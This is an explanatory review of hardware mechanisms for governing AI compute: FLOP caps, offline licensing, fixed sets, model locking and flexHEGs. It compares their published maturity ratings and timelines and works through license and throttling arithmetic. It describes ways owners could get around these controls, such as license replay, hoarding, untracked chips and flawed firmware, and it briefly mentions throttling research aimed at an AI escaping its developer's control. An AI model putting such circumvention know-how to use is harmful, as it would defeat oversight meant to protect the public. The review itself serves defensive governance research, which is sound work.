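# Hardware mechanisms for governing AI compared: maturity, tamper resistance, ease of implementation and research time

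## What the five mechanisms do and which chip features they use

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a computer chip, or of the equipment around it, that reports how people use the chip or limits what they can do with it. The chips here are AI accelerators (AI chips), processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) Nvidia sells to data centers. Since 2023, researchers in computer security and AI policy have proposed ways to build limits on AI development into these chips, so that a government, or several governments bound by an agreement, would not have to rely only on what developers choose to report. Five proposals come up repeatedly: FLOP caps, offline licensing, fixed sets, model locking, and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs).

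### Why chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has data or an algorithm can copy it, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and customs officers can stop at a border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can withhold chips through export controls, and the number of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

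Few companies make the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names TSMC in fabrication, Nvidia in design, and ASML and a handful of others in manufacturing equipment, most of them in countries allied with the United States. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would affect almost no other computing. Design may become less concentrated, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started their own chip projects.

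Some rules already depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and puts extra duties on the developer. A US executive order required reports on large training runs until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures that developers supplied. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the US or the UK, and hardware mechanisms are meant to provide one.

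Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, conceded that the case for governing chips holds only as long as the most capable models need large-scale training. By then, manufacturers had also sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Better algorithms keep lowering the computation needed for a given capability, so Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want regulators to revise any compute threshold regularly.

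### What a training run involves

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Training starts from random weights. The chips process a batch of data, measure how far the model's output is from the target, and calculate which way and how strongly to change each weight to reduce the error. These calculated changes are called gradients. The chips then adjust the weights and repeat the cycle thousands or millions of times. During inference, when the finished model is used, the weights stay fixed and the chips combine them with a user's input to produce an answer.

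The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards and put one on each chip. Throughout the training run, the chips exchange gradients and intermediate results over links called the interconnect. Shavit notes that inference needs far less bandwidth between chips than training does, so a limit on the interconnect mainly affects training.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, for example multiplying two numbers that have fractional parts. FLOP counts operations in total, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. The difference is that between a car's odometer and its speedometer. (Many papers write the rate as FLOPS, which invites confusion.)

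A run at the EU's threshold makes a convenient reference case. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, then

10^25 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs roughly 3,200 chips to finish in 90 days. The same work would take about 290 days on 1,000 chips, or 29 days on 10,000.

The result depends on the chips' assumed peak speed and the share of it they achieve. Shavit puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, at 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The reference case uses a working assumption that the chips average 40% of that speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Shavit assumed full peak speed and estimated about 115,000 H100-days for a run of almost the same size, against about 290,000 here. Utilization explains nearly all of the difference. A chip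 twice as fast would halve the count, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need ten times as many chips.

The reference case also shows why it matters whether a law sets its limit in FLOP or FLOP/s. The revoked US order covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 3,200 H100s peaks at 3.2 × 10^18, about 3% of that, but would still cross the EU's limit on total computation within three months.

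### What each mechanism limits

A FLOP cap limits the total computation in a training run. The chips, or a processor attached to them, count the run's operations and halt it at a set number. The count has to cover the whole run because a single chip from the reference case would need almost 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Offline licensing limits permission to run. A chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid hardware license, a signed digital permit that runs out after a set amount of work or time. After that the chip stops or slows down until its operator loads a new one. The permit can arrive on physical media, so the chip needs no internet connection, hence "offline". (An export license, by contrast, is a government's permission to ship the chip abroad.)

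A fixed set limits the size of a cluster by letting chips exchange data quickly within a predetermined group, or pod, but only slowly with anything outside it. If a pod held 256 chips, the reference run would take about three years, unless the operator found a way to train across several pods over the slow links.

Model locking limits what people can do with the finished model. The hardware encrypts the weights during training, and only approved chips or key holders can decrypt them. The developer can still train and test the model but needs an outside body's consent to release it. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it.

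A flexHEG can limit any of these things, depending on the rules loaded into it. The AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with an auditable "guarantee processor", which is placed between the chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions passing through. Authorized parties can update the rules after sale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists compute limits, operating licenses, maximum cluster sizes and encrypted weights among the possible rules, which covers all four of the other mechanisms.

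The comparison is therefore partly between rules and a machine for enforcing rules. A FLOP cap could run on a flexHEG or on plain firmware, and that choice heavily affects how hard the cap is to build or break. The rules also overlap. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a license as a FLOP budget, which makes it similar to a cap. But the budget applies to a single chip, whereas a training cap has to count the FLOP used across every chip that trained the model.

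### How a chip checks and proves what it is running

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip, and the manufacturer can update it after sale. It is the cheapest place to put a restriction, and Shavit mentions that Nvidia has done this commercially, using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. But the restriction is of little use if the owner can install altered firmware that lacks the restriction.

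Public-key signatures address this problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. To sign a message, they use the private key to compute a signature specific to that message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail.

In secure boot, a chip checks the signature on its firmware each time it starts, before running it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the process on the H100. A small security processor starts first, verifies Nvidia's signatures on the firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the GPU, and only then launches that firmware. This chain of checks begins with the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds secret keys and on which the other security checks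 depend. Nvidia burns a unique key into each H100 during manufacture, and only a dedicated security processor inside the GPU can read it.

Attestation lets outsiders check a chip's identity or the software it has loaded. The chip produces a signed statement, and a remote party can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. These techniques are in everyday use. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives examples in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024): on-chip checks keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised its data-center chips, and many multiplayer games use a security module to deter cheating.

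For governance, a chip must both verify signatures and produce them. It checks the signature on an incoming license with the regulator's public key, which need not be secret but which the owner must not be able to replace. It signs outgoing attestations with its own private key, which the owner must not be able to read.

Limiting computation through a license or a cap also requires a counter that the owner cannot roll back and that keeps its count when the power is off. The H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links, but engineers built them for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset them.

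O'Gara and colleagues and Petrie and colleagues describe the parts from which engineers would build each mechanism:

| Mechanism | Main chip features it needs |
|---|---|
| FLOP cap | Meters the owner cannot reset; signed messages between chips, so that counts add up over a run; a way to halt the chip |
| Offline licensing | Secure boot; the license issuer's public key in unchangeable memory; a device number; a usage meter |
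| Fixed set | A root of trust; a way for chips to identify each other; control over the speed of links leaving the pod |
| Model locking | Encryption of weights leaving the chip; decryption keys the owner cannot read |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor with signing and encryption; a secure enclosure that detects intrusion and can erase keys |

Much of this exists on current chips, but for a different purpose. Nvidia sells it as confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the data center. The security model does not cover attackers who open the chip package and probe the circuits inside. When these features are used for governance, the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who has the time and physical access that such an attack requires.

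The other shortfall has been scale. Nvidia's confidential computing can now run across eight GPUs in one server, so Ansari's April 2026 description of it as limited to one GPU at a time is out of date. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on eight GPUs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, with encrypted links between them. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its speed, and training lost 10 to 13%. The tests did not cover traffic between servers, and the reference run would need 400 such servers.

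### Where the proposals came from

Shavit's 2023 design would monitor training without blocking it. Firmware would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, and inspectors would check a sample of chips against the developer's records. Proposals in January 2024 focused on enforcement. CNAS proposed a security module that would stop a chip without a current operating license, and Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, set out the fixed set and offline licensing, as O'Gara and colleagues recount. That April, Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described a version of licensing that a firmware update could deliver to existing chips. FlexHEGs were originally the idea of researcher David Dalrymple. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, listed FLOP limits,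 licenses and encrypted weights among their uses and forecast convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort. Dalrymple had imagined a flawless device that enforced agreed rules by itself and never had to report to anyone. By April 2025, he and his co-authors, including Petrie, judged key parts of that vision infeasible for early versions and widened the definition to include devices that verify claims without enforcing rules. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues brought all five mechanisms together, drawing largely on a 2024 survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and rated them side by side.

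## The published side-by-side ratings and where they come from

Al Ramiah and seven colleagues wrote the September 2025 paper that rates the five mechanisms against each other. Six of the eight describe themselves as independent. The other two are Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most capable AI, and Farhan Shafiq of Think Safe AI, who led the project under AI Safety Camp, a program that convenes research teams. The group wants what it calls a Compute Pause Button, a set of rules and devices that would let governments temporarily stop training runs above an agreed amount of computation, anywhere in the world. It cites a forecast that leading labs could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, so a mechanism that needs five years of research would arrive too late for this purpose.

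The five hardware mechanisms make up less than half of the plan, which also includes chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, export controls and production limits. Slightly condensed, the ratings are:

| Mechanism | Primary purpose | Tamper resistance | Ease of implementation | Research needed | Downsides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEGs | Secure enforcement of rules in hardware | High | Difficult: new chips, or a retrofit of existing ones | Several years | Long research and deployment; not yet deployable |
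| FLOP caps | A ceiling on computation, built into hardware | High | Same as flexHEGs | Same as flexHEGs | Depend on flexHEGs; developers may split a run into smaller tasks |
| Offline licensing | FLOP quotas that an outside body approves | Low, if in firmware | Easy: a firmware update for existing chips | Within a year | Circumvention; forged licenses |
| Fixed sets | No large training runs, through limits on links between chips | Medium | Medium: changes to network equipment, though limits built into chips are more reliable | Under 1 year | Distributed training gets around them in part |
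| Model locking | No unauthorized release of trained weights | High, if the hardware is secure | Difficult: chips need adapting | 1–5 years | No protection against misuse by the developer |

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not define high, medium or low, or explain how they chose between them. They cite sources only for the research times, so readers can check only those ratings.

### Where the research times come from

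The times for fixed sets and model locking both come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalog of more than 100 measures for checking whether countries keep an agreement on AI. In both cases, the paper gives the time for a different measure from the one in the table.

For fixed sets, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite page 35 of Scher and Thiergart's report, which describes limits on network bandwidth between servers. These limits don't change the chips. Scher and Thiergart list them under the heading "speculative differences", in a group of methods for telling training from inference by outside measurements, and estimate that they would take under a year.

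Scher and Thiergart's appendix has two closer matches. One is to arrange existing chips in small pods, throttle the network between the pods, and have inspectors and cameras confirm that nobody changes the wiring. That would take one to two years. The other, the only entry they call a "Fixed Set", is for manufacturers to build chips that can exchange data quickly with only a small predetermined group, for example 128 others. They estimate that this would take three to five years and note that it means replacing hardware. In their text, Al Ramiah and colleagues expect limits built into chips to need multiple years of research and the cooperation of manufacturers, but their table has room for only one number, and they chose the shortest estimate.

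The figure for model locking fits even less well. The page cited for it, page 51, gives one to five years for keeping a model's weights inside the data center where the developer trained them. That involves securing the building with good defenses, continuous monitoring, and protection against insiders who work for the country that runs the site. Unlike model locking, it does not require chips to encrypt anything.

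Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years for encrypted weights that only certain chips can decrypt (page 109). This only approximately matches model locking, which also needs an outside body to hold the keys and approve each release. They also warn that an attacker with physical access could probably extract a chip's private key unless the manufacturer hardens the chip substantially, which is relevant to the "High" rating in the tamper-resistance column.

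Both citations lead to shortened tables in the body of Scher and Thiergart's text, one with 11 of 34 entries and the other with 12 of 29. The closer matches appear only in the full tables at the back, which may be why the poorly matching figures were used.

The rating for offline licensing cites the right source. Petrie's 2024 paper on a firmware-based design does put offline licensing within a year. But Scher and Thiergart, who list that paper as earlier work on the same idea, estimate one to three years. They assume a tougher opponent, a state that may spend billions of dollars on getting around the controls, and they consider firmware licenses on current chips very unlikely to hold against such a state without extra measures such as security cameras. They say these licenses also need protection against reinstalling older firmware. Nvidia's H100 appears to have this already, but they doubt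 that it is secure enough and estimate two to five years for a version that is. So a year may be enough to ship an update, but preventing a chip's owner from removing it takes longer.

The "several years" estimate for flexHEGs comes from an interim report that Petrie, Aarne and two co-authors published in August 2024. As Ansari quotes it, the phrase refers to how long it could take to reach high standards of physical security. The four were confident that some variant was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for the main design. They think a team could design and test a version for chips already in use in under two years, but that building the same protection into the AI chip itself would take more like three to five. The "New chips, or a retrofit" entry in the ease column therefore covers two projects of quite different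 length.

The table lists no separate source for FLOP caps, only "same as flexHEGs". Scher and Thiergart also have no separate entry for them. They treat counting operations as one job a flexHEG could do, and a fixed amount of FLOP as one term a firmware license could contain.

| Mechanism | Published time | What that figure describes | Closest estimate in Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEGs | Several years | Reaching high physical security | 2–5 years; under 2 to design and test one retrofit version |
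| FLOP caps | Same as flexHEGs | No separate source | 2–5 years on a flexHEG; 1–3 years as a term of a firmware license |
| Offline licensing | Within a year | A firmware update for existing chips | 1–3 years |
| Fixed sets | Under 1 year | Bandwidth limits between servers | 1–2 years with network equipment; 3–5 years built into chips |
| Model locking | 1–5 years | Keeping weights inside a data center | 2–4 years |

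The biggest change is to fixed sets, which tie with licensing as the quickest option in the published table but are among the slowest when built into the chip. The other ranges overlap so much that they hardly support a ranking. For example, a license that took three years would arrive after a flexHEG that took two.

### What the estimates assume

Scher and Thiergart give each measure a number of years and a feasibility grade. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical obstacle, or in their words "the world basically knows how to do this". "Medium" means the measure needs some innovation, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. "Low" means the measure is very difficult technically or particularly hard politically.

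These grades don't measure tamper resistance, although Al Ramiah and colleagues use the same words to rate it. They also do little to distinguish the five mechanisms. FlexHEGs, firmware licenses, fixed sets built into chips and encrypted weights are all graded "Medium", and only the limits on network equipment are graded "High".

A measure rated "Medium" can still take five years, because the figure of 200 experts covers only the innovation. Scher and Thiergart expect that implementing many of the measures would occupy thousands of people, but they treat this as easy because every estimate assumes worldwide political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly and without a thorough analysis.

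Al Ramiah and colleagues carried the numbers over without that assumption. They state that they do not take political will or mature technology for granted, yet two of their five research times come from estimates that assume full political will. If governments have not agreed on a pause, those times are better read as minimums. The column heading, "Research needed", adds to the confusion because it suggests laboratory time, whereas Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design a measure and put it in place. For measures that need new AI chips, that includes the time for those chips to become a significant share of the total.

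The estimates also don't translate into calendar dates, because they count from when governments begin the all-out effort that Scher and Thiergart imagine. "Two to five years" therefore did not mean 2026 to 2029, even though the original publication dates from November 2024, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms. Without such an effort, a mechanism that was three years away in 2024 can still be three years away.

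The two groups also want different things from the hardware. Scher and Thiergart were looking for ways to detect violations and treated preventing them as out of scope. Al Ramiah and colleagues want technical mechanisms that make a forbidden training run physically or cryptographically infeasible, if possible without depending on anyone's cooperation. A throttled network monitored by camera works well for detection, because inspectors find out if the operator plugs in a faster cable. For prevention, it is a weak substitute for a chip that blocks communication.

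### A platform rated alongside rules

A flexHEG could enforce any of the other four mechanisms, so some of the table's ratings describe a rule and others describe the hardware the authors happened to pair with a rule.

FLOP caps and offline licensing show the problem best. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate caps as highly tamper-resistant, difficult to implement and several years away, and licensing as weakly tamper-resistant, easy to implement and within a year of being ready. But they rated caps as they would work on a flexHEG and licensing as it would work in firmware. Most of the ratings would be reversed if caps were rated in firmware and licensing on a flexHEG. They chose firmware for licensing because, for licensing and fixed sets, they concentrated on versions that could be ready sooner. They note that flexHEGs could later make both harder to tamper with.

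Several of the table's security ratings reflect a single expectation its authors hold, that sealed hardware is more secure than firmware. That expectation is reasonable, but it does not show that caps are more secure than licenses.

That expectation is also still untested, so the "high" rating for flexHEGs describes what engineers hope they will withstand. Al Ramiah and colleagues call flexHEGs conceptual and say that they are not yet available. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had yet fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate model locking "high, if implemented with secure hardware", which is nearly circular. They give no reason for rating fixed sets "medium". They acknowledge that the version with network equipment depends on the integrity of the data center and on continuing oversight, so its tamper resistance depends mostly on how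 good the inspectors are.

The downsides column also mixes different kinds of problem. For flexHEGs it lists only delay, but Scher and Thiergart raise a harder difficulty. Each country would have to trust that no other had hidden a back door in the processor or the enclosure. Task splitting appears only under FLOP caps, although Al Ramiah and colleagues point out in their text that a developer could also use it against a fixed set. Model locking has a drawback that matters more for a pause than the one listed. It takes effect only after training, when the run that the pause was meant to prevent has already happened. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with caps or licenses.

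### Ansari's ratings by technology readiness

Ansari, who works in computing and engineering at the University of Chester, reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms on a different basis. The scale adapts technology readiness levels (TRLs), a system that engineers use to grade a technology from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a proven product. It has four tiers:

| Tier | TRL | Meaning |
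|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but no working prototype |
| Speculative | 1 | A concept without a clear way to build it |

Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms have two ratings because one version is much more developed than another. This distinction would have helped in the 2025 table.

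The 20 categories do not line up exactly with the five mechanisms, but four of the five have a reasonable counterpart:

| Mechanism | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Closest category in Ansari | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEGs | Difficult; several years | FlexHEG-based verifiable claims | Requires R&D |
| FLOP caps | Difficult; several years | On-chip compute metering | Requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | Easy; within a year | Remote attestation through cryptographic licensing; hardware-enforced compute licensing | Near-term if built on existing commercial security features; requires R&D if it has to resist states or work in hardware |
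| Fixed sets | Medium; under a year | Chip-to-chip networking restrictions | Near-term for limits outside the chip; speculative for limits in the chip |
| Model locking | Difficult; 1–5 years | None | Not rated |

The two sources agree on flexHEGs and FLOP caps, except on whether a cap needs a flexHEG. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat caps as dependent on flexHEGs, but Ansari describes two other places to put the meter, in small security blocks spread across the chip or in the performance counters that chips already have. The counters would be the cheapest option and the weakest against a hostile owner. A rudimentary cap could therefore be built before flexHEGs are available.

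The disagreement over licensing is mostly about how secure it has to be. "Easy" and "near-term" are compatible if the license only has to work on a cooperative owner's chips. Ansari moves licensing down a tier if it has to survive an attack by a government with physical access. Al Ramiah and colleagues keep the "easy" rating and record the weakness in another column, so a reader who looks only at the columns for ease and time will get too favorable an impression.

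The 2025 table and Ansari disagree most about fixed sets. The table rates them as easier to build than flexHEGs, while Ansari puts those built into chips in the lowest tier, below flexHEGs. The case for such a low rating is weak. Ansari cites earlier researchers who wrote that chips with networking limits do not exist but could potentially be developed, which sounds like "requires R&D" on Ansari's own scale. Much of the surrounding discussion is about whether the limits would still work as developers learn to train models over slow connections. That is a serious objection, but it concerns how useful the limits would be, not how hard they are to build. Scher and Thiergart, who separated these two questions more clearly, thought that fixed sets in chips needed some innovation and three to five years. Their estimate is probably the better guide to the engineering. All three sources agree that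 limits outside the chip could come sooner.

Model locking has no counterpart among the 20 categories. The nearest is multiparty cryptographic control, which Ansari rates as speculative. In that category, the parties would approve a training run before it starts, not the release of a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that several parties could share the power to decrypt a locked model. That version would raise some of the same open questions, such as who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them does not respond.

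Ansari's scale doesn't give timelines in years, so Ansari takes those from CNAS, which estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. New chips would then take further years to spread. The CNAS range overlaps with Scher and Thiergart's two to five years for flexHEGs, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all of these authors worked from the same few design proposals, mainly Petrie's, RAND's and CNAS's own. Ansari also draws on Al Ramiah and colleagues for FLOP caps and the doubts about fixed sets. The readiness ratings are Ansari's own judgments, not those of an expert panel.

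Politics is handled differently in the three sets of ratings. Scher and Thiergart exclude it by assuming that governments would cooperate. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave it out of their table, so "easy" for licensing refers only to the work of updating firmware. Ansari gives two ratings to disabling chips remotely by withholding a license. The technology is rated "requires R&D", and the politics "speculative", because countries that import chips would be unlikely to accept that another state could switch those chips off.

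## Offline licensing: chips that need a renewable permit

Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it has allowance left, and only an outside issuer can top up that allowance, by sending a new license. To shut the chip down, the issuer stops sending licenses. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that the default has to be "off" because nobody can reliably send a shutdown command to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. An owner could keep a chip running by blocking a shutdown command, but not by blocking licenses.

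### One round of licensing

The designs differ in detail, but a round goes roughly like this:

1. The chip outputs its device number, which its owner can read but not change. In some designs it also outputs a nonce, a random number that it has just generated and will use only once.
2. The owner passes these numbers to the issuer, which decides whether the owner may go on using the chip.
3. If the issuer approves, it writes a small file containing the device number, the nonce or a serial number, and an allowance of use. It signs the file with its private key.
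4. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, then checks that the license is meant for this chip and is new.
5. The chip adds the allowance to its meter, which counts down as the chip works.
6. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another license.

Licensing doesn't need a live connection. Petrie's 2024 paper on the firmware version suggests that the owner of a data center with no outside network link could collect the device numbers and email them to the regulator. Somebody could then carry the licenses in on a storage device.

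The signature check rejects forged licenses and genuine licenses edited to raise the allowance. Copying one license onto thousands of chips fails because its device number matches only one of them. Replay, in which the owner loads the same genuine license into the same chip repeatedly, is harder to prevent.

One defense is to number the licenses in rising order. The chip records the highest number it has accepted and rejects any license whose number isn't higher. But if the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory before loading a license and restore the old contents once the license's allowance runs out. Petrie therefore prefers to keep the record in fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but not repair.

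The other defense uses the nonce and needs no permanent record. The chip generates a fresh number for each request, so an old license carries the wrong one. Petrie's 2025 paper imagines a million chips, each with 1,000 checking circuits that take two licenses a day for five years. That makes about 4 × 10^12 past licenses, and the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches one of them is about 10^-26. (The paper gives figures ten times as high, apparently through an arithmetic slip, but the chance is negligible either way.)

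### What a refused renewal stops

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Nvidia lists a top clock speed of 1,755 MHz for one version of the H100, so on that chip the license would last

10^15 ÷ (1.755 × 10^9 per second) ≈ 5.7 × 10^5 seconds,

or 6.6 days. A 30-day license would need about 4.5 × 10^15 cycles.

The reference run used 3,200 chips for 90 days. If each license lasted 30 days, the issuer would sign 9,600 licenses, three for each chip. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a chip performs about 10^21 FLOP during one license, roughly a ten-thousandth of the run's total.

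Suppose the issuer stops renewing permits on day 45. Each chip keeps running because it has 15 days of allowance left. Together, those allowances are worth 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the run. The chips stop on day 60, with two-thirds of the training done and the total at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold.

The worst moment for a refusal is just after a renewal, when the whole allowance remains:

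| License length | Licenses for the whole run | Most computation left after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (33% of the run) |
| 7 days | 41,600 | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP (8%) |
| 1 day | 288,000 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP (1%) |

These figures assume that owners hold one license per chip at a time. An owner who collected all three monthly licenses at the start could finish the run even if the issuer later refused to sign more. Petrie suggests that issuers require an attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before signing new ones. But Petrie also wants chips to store spare licenses to avoid needless interruptions, and each spare adds another full allowance to the last column.

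Refusing a license stops particular chips but may not stop the training run, because the developer still has the latest saved copy of the weights. With another 3,200 licensed chips, they could load that copy and finish in a month. The issuer therefore has to know which chips a developer can use, or combine licensing with a FLOP cap that counts across chips.

Clock cycles are also a crude measure of training. A chip uses up its allowance just as fast when it is used to answer customers' questions, so refusing a license would shut down any commercial service on those chips. The figure of 10^21 FLOP per license assumes 40% utilization, and a developer who managed to reach full utilization would get 2.5 times as much computation from the same license.

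### Petrie's firmware version

Petrie meant the 2024 firmware update to be the simplest possible version of licensing, and estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The update is probably easier to build than Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the firmware doesn't have to distinguish one workload from another.

The design leans entirely on security features that the chip already has. Petrie ranks them as follows:

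| Feature | Why licensing needs it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Keeps out altered firmware and old versions without the license check | High |
| Permanent memory that the owner cannot modify | Holds the device number and the record of used licenses | High, unless the chip requests a new license at every start |
| Attestation | Shows the issuer which firmware the chip can run and that the owner is not hoarding licenses | Medium |
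| Several meters | Lets the chip compare readings and notice tampering | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or tamper proofing | Lets inspectors find physical attacks, or disables the chip during one | Medium |

Petrie examines one candidate, the H100, and quotes its product brief, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. Rollback protection implies that the chip has some memory the owner can't rewrite, so the H100 seems to have everything in the "High" rows.

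The brief attributes these features to the CEC, a security chip separate from the GPU, but Nvidia says in a notice to customers that some data-center products have the CEC's functions removed. These products keep secure boot and rollback protection because the GPU has its own root of trust, but they lose the CEC's firmware attestation and key revocation. Losing the CEC's attestation may not matter much, because Nvidia also lists attested boot among the features built into Hopper, the H100's generation.

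Documentation for other chips is patchier. Nvidia has authenticated GPU firmware since the V100, three generations before the H100, and added a way to revoke old firmware in the generations between. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* shows that Blackwell GPUs start up through the same kind of internal security processor as the H100. Nvidia's guide to the DGX B200, a Blackwell server, describes a block on unsigned firmware. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, some Hopper systems can't roll back to version 1.7.1 or earlier once they run 1.8.0 in a secure mode. A licensing update would also need to prevent rollback.

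Petrie guesses that these chips have tens or hundreds of unused bits of permanent memory, but the actual number is unclear. If each license burns one fuse (one bit), five years of monthly licenses take 60 bits, weekly licenses take 260, and daily ones more than 1,800. Restarts use up more, because a chip in this design forfeits its unused allowance when it loses power. A chip with 100 spare bits would therefore need long licenses, which leave more computation available after a renewal is refused.

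Chips without the necessary features stay outside the licensing system for as long as they work. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that a developer could add such chips to a cluster of newer, tracked ones and push a training run over a legal threshold without the regulator knowing. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, argues that licensing offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has it. That is close to true for a run of 3,200 chips, given how many older chips are in circulation, but less convincing for a run of 320,000, because that many unlicensed chips are much harder to assemble unnoticed.

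Another weakness of firmware is that later patches can't fully fix a flaw in a signed release. Rollback protection only rejects versions older than the minimum recorded on that particular chip, so an owner who never installs the next release can exploit the flaw indefinitely. The security module that CNAS proposed would block any chip without up-to-date firmware, and an issuer could likewise refuse licenses to owners who don't update. But refusing a license has no effect on an owner who has already bypassed the license check.

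### RAND's throttle

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND divided the mechanism into licenses, meters and throttling actions. In their design, an unlicensed chip keeps running at about 1% of its normal performance, whereas Petrie's firmware stops it from computing anything.

For large training runs the difference is small. If the 3,200 chips dropped to 1% on day 60, the remaining 30 days of work would take 3,000 days, more than eight years. Doing the whole run in 90 days on unlicensed chips would require 320,000 of them. But 1% may be enough to test a chip or run a small program.

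RAND also left more choice about what to meter. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce its list, which includes uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles. Traffic between chips points to training or inference spread over many chips, while energy and cycles show only that the chip is busy. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. A chip may also have several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering with one. Metering several quantities would make tampering harder still, and regulators could change the mix if training methods changed.

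A throttle could also restrict just one of these resources. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) worked out how a chip might do this, though they were mainly worried about an AI system escaping its developer's control. They simulated an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, and gradually cut its memory resources while it ran parts of language models.

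Shrinking the L2 cache, a shared on-chip memory, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by up to 80% but had almost no effect on how fast the model generated its answer. Slowing access to the cache slowed answer generation instead, with almost no effect on prompt processing. The circuits for the four controls that Ma and colleagues recommend would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage cells. Performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a millisecond.

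Such a throttle would be cheap and quick, but an 80% cut falls well short of RAND's 99%. It would stretch the last month of the reference run to five months. Slowing the chip to 1% of its normal speed would require combining several controls or halting it most of the time. Ma and colleagues simulated only inference. A smaller cache might slow training as it slows prompt processing, since both rely heavily on large matrix multiplications.

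### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design requires new chips but would be much more secure. Designers would scatter thousands of "security blocks" across the chip, each with its own random number generator, signature checker and meter. Each block would also do a small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right, but only while its allowance lasted. An attacker who destroyed a block would lose the part of the chip that did that job.

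The blocks need surprisingly little room. Most of a block is the signature checker, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on a chip with 80 billion transistors, like the H100:

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10^8 transistors

(4 × 10^8) ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.005, or 0.5%.

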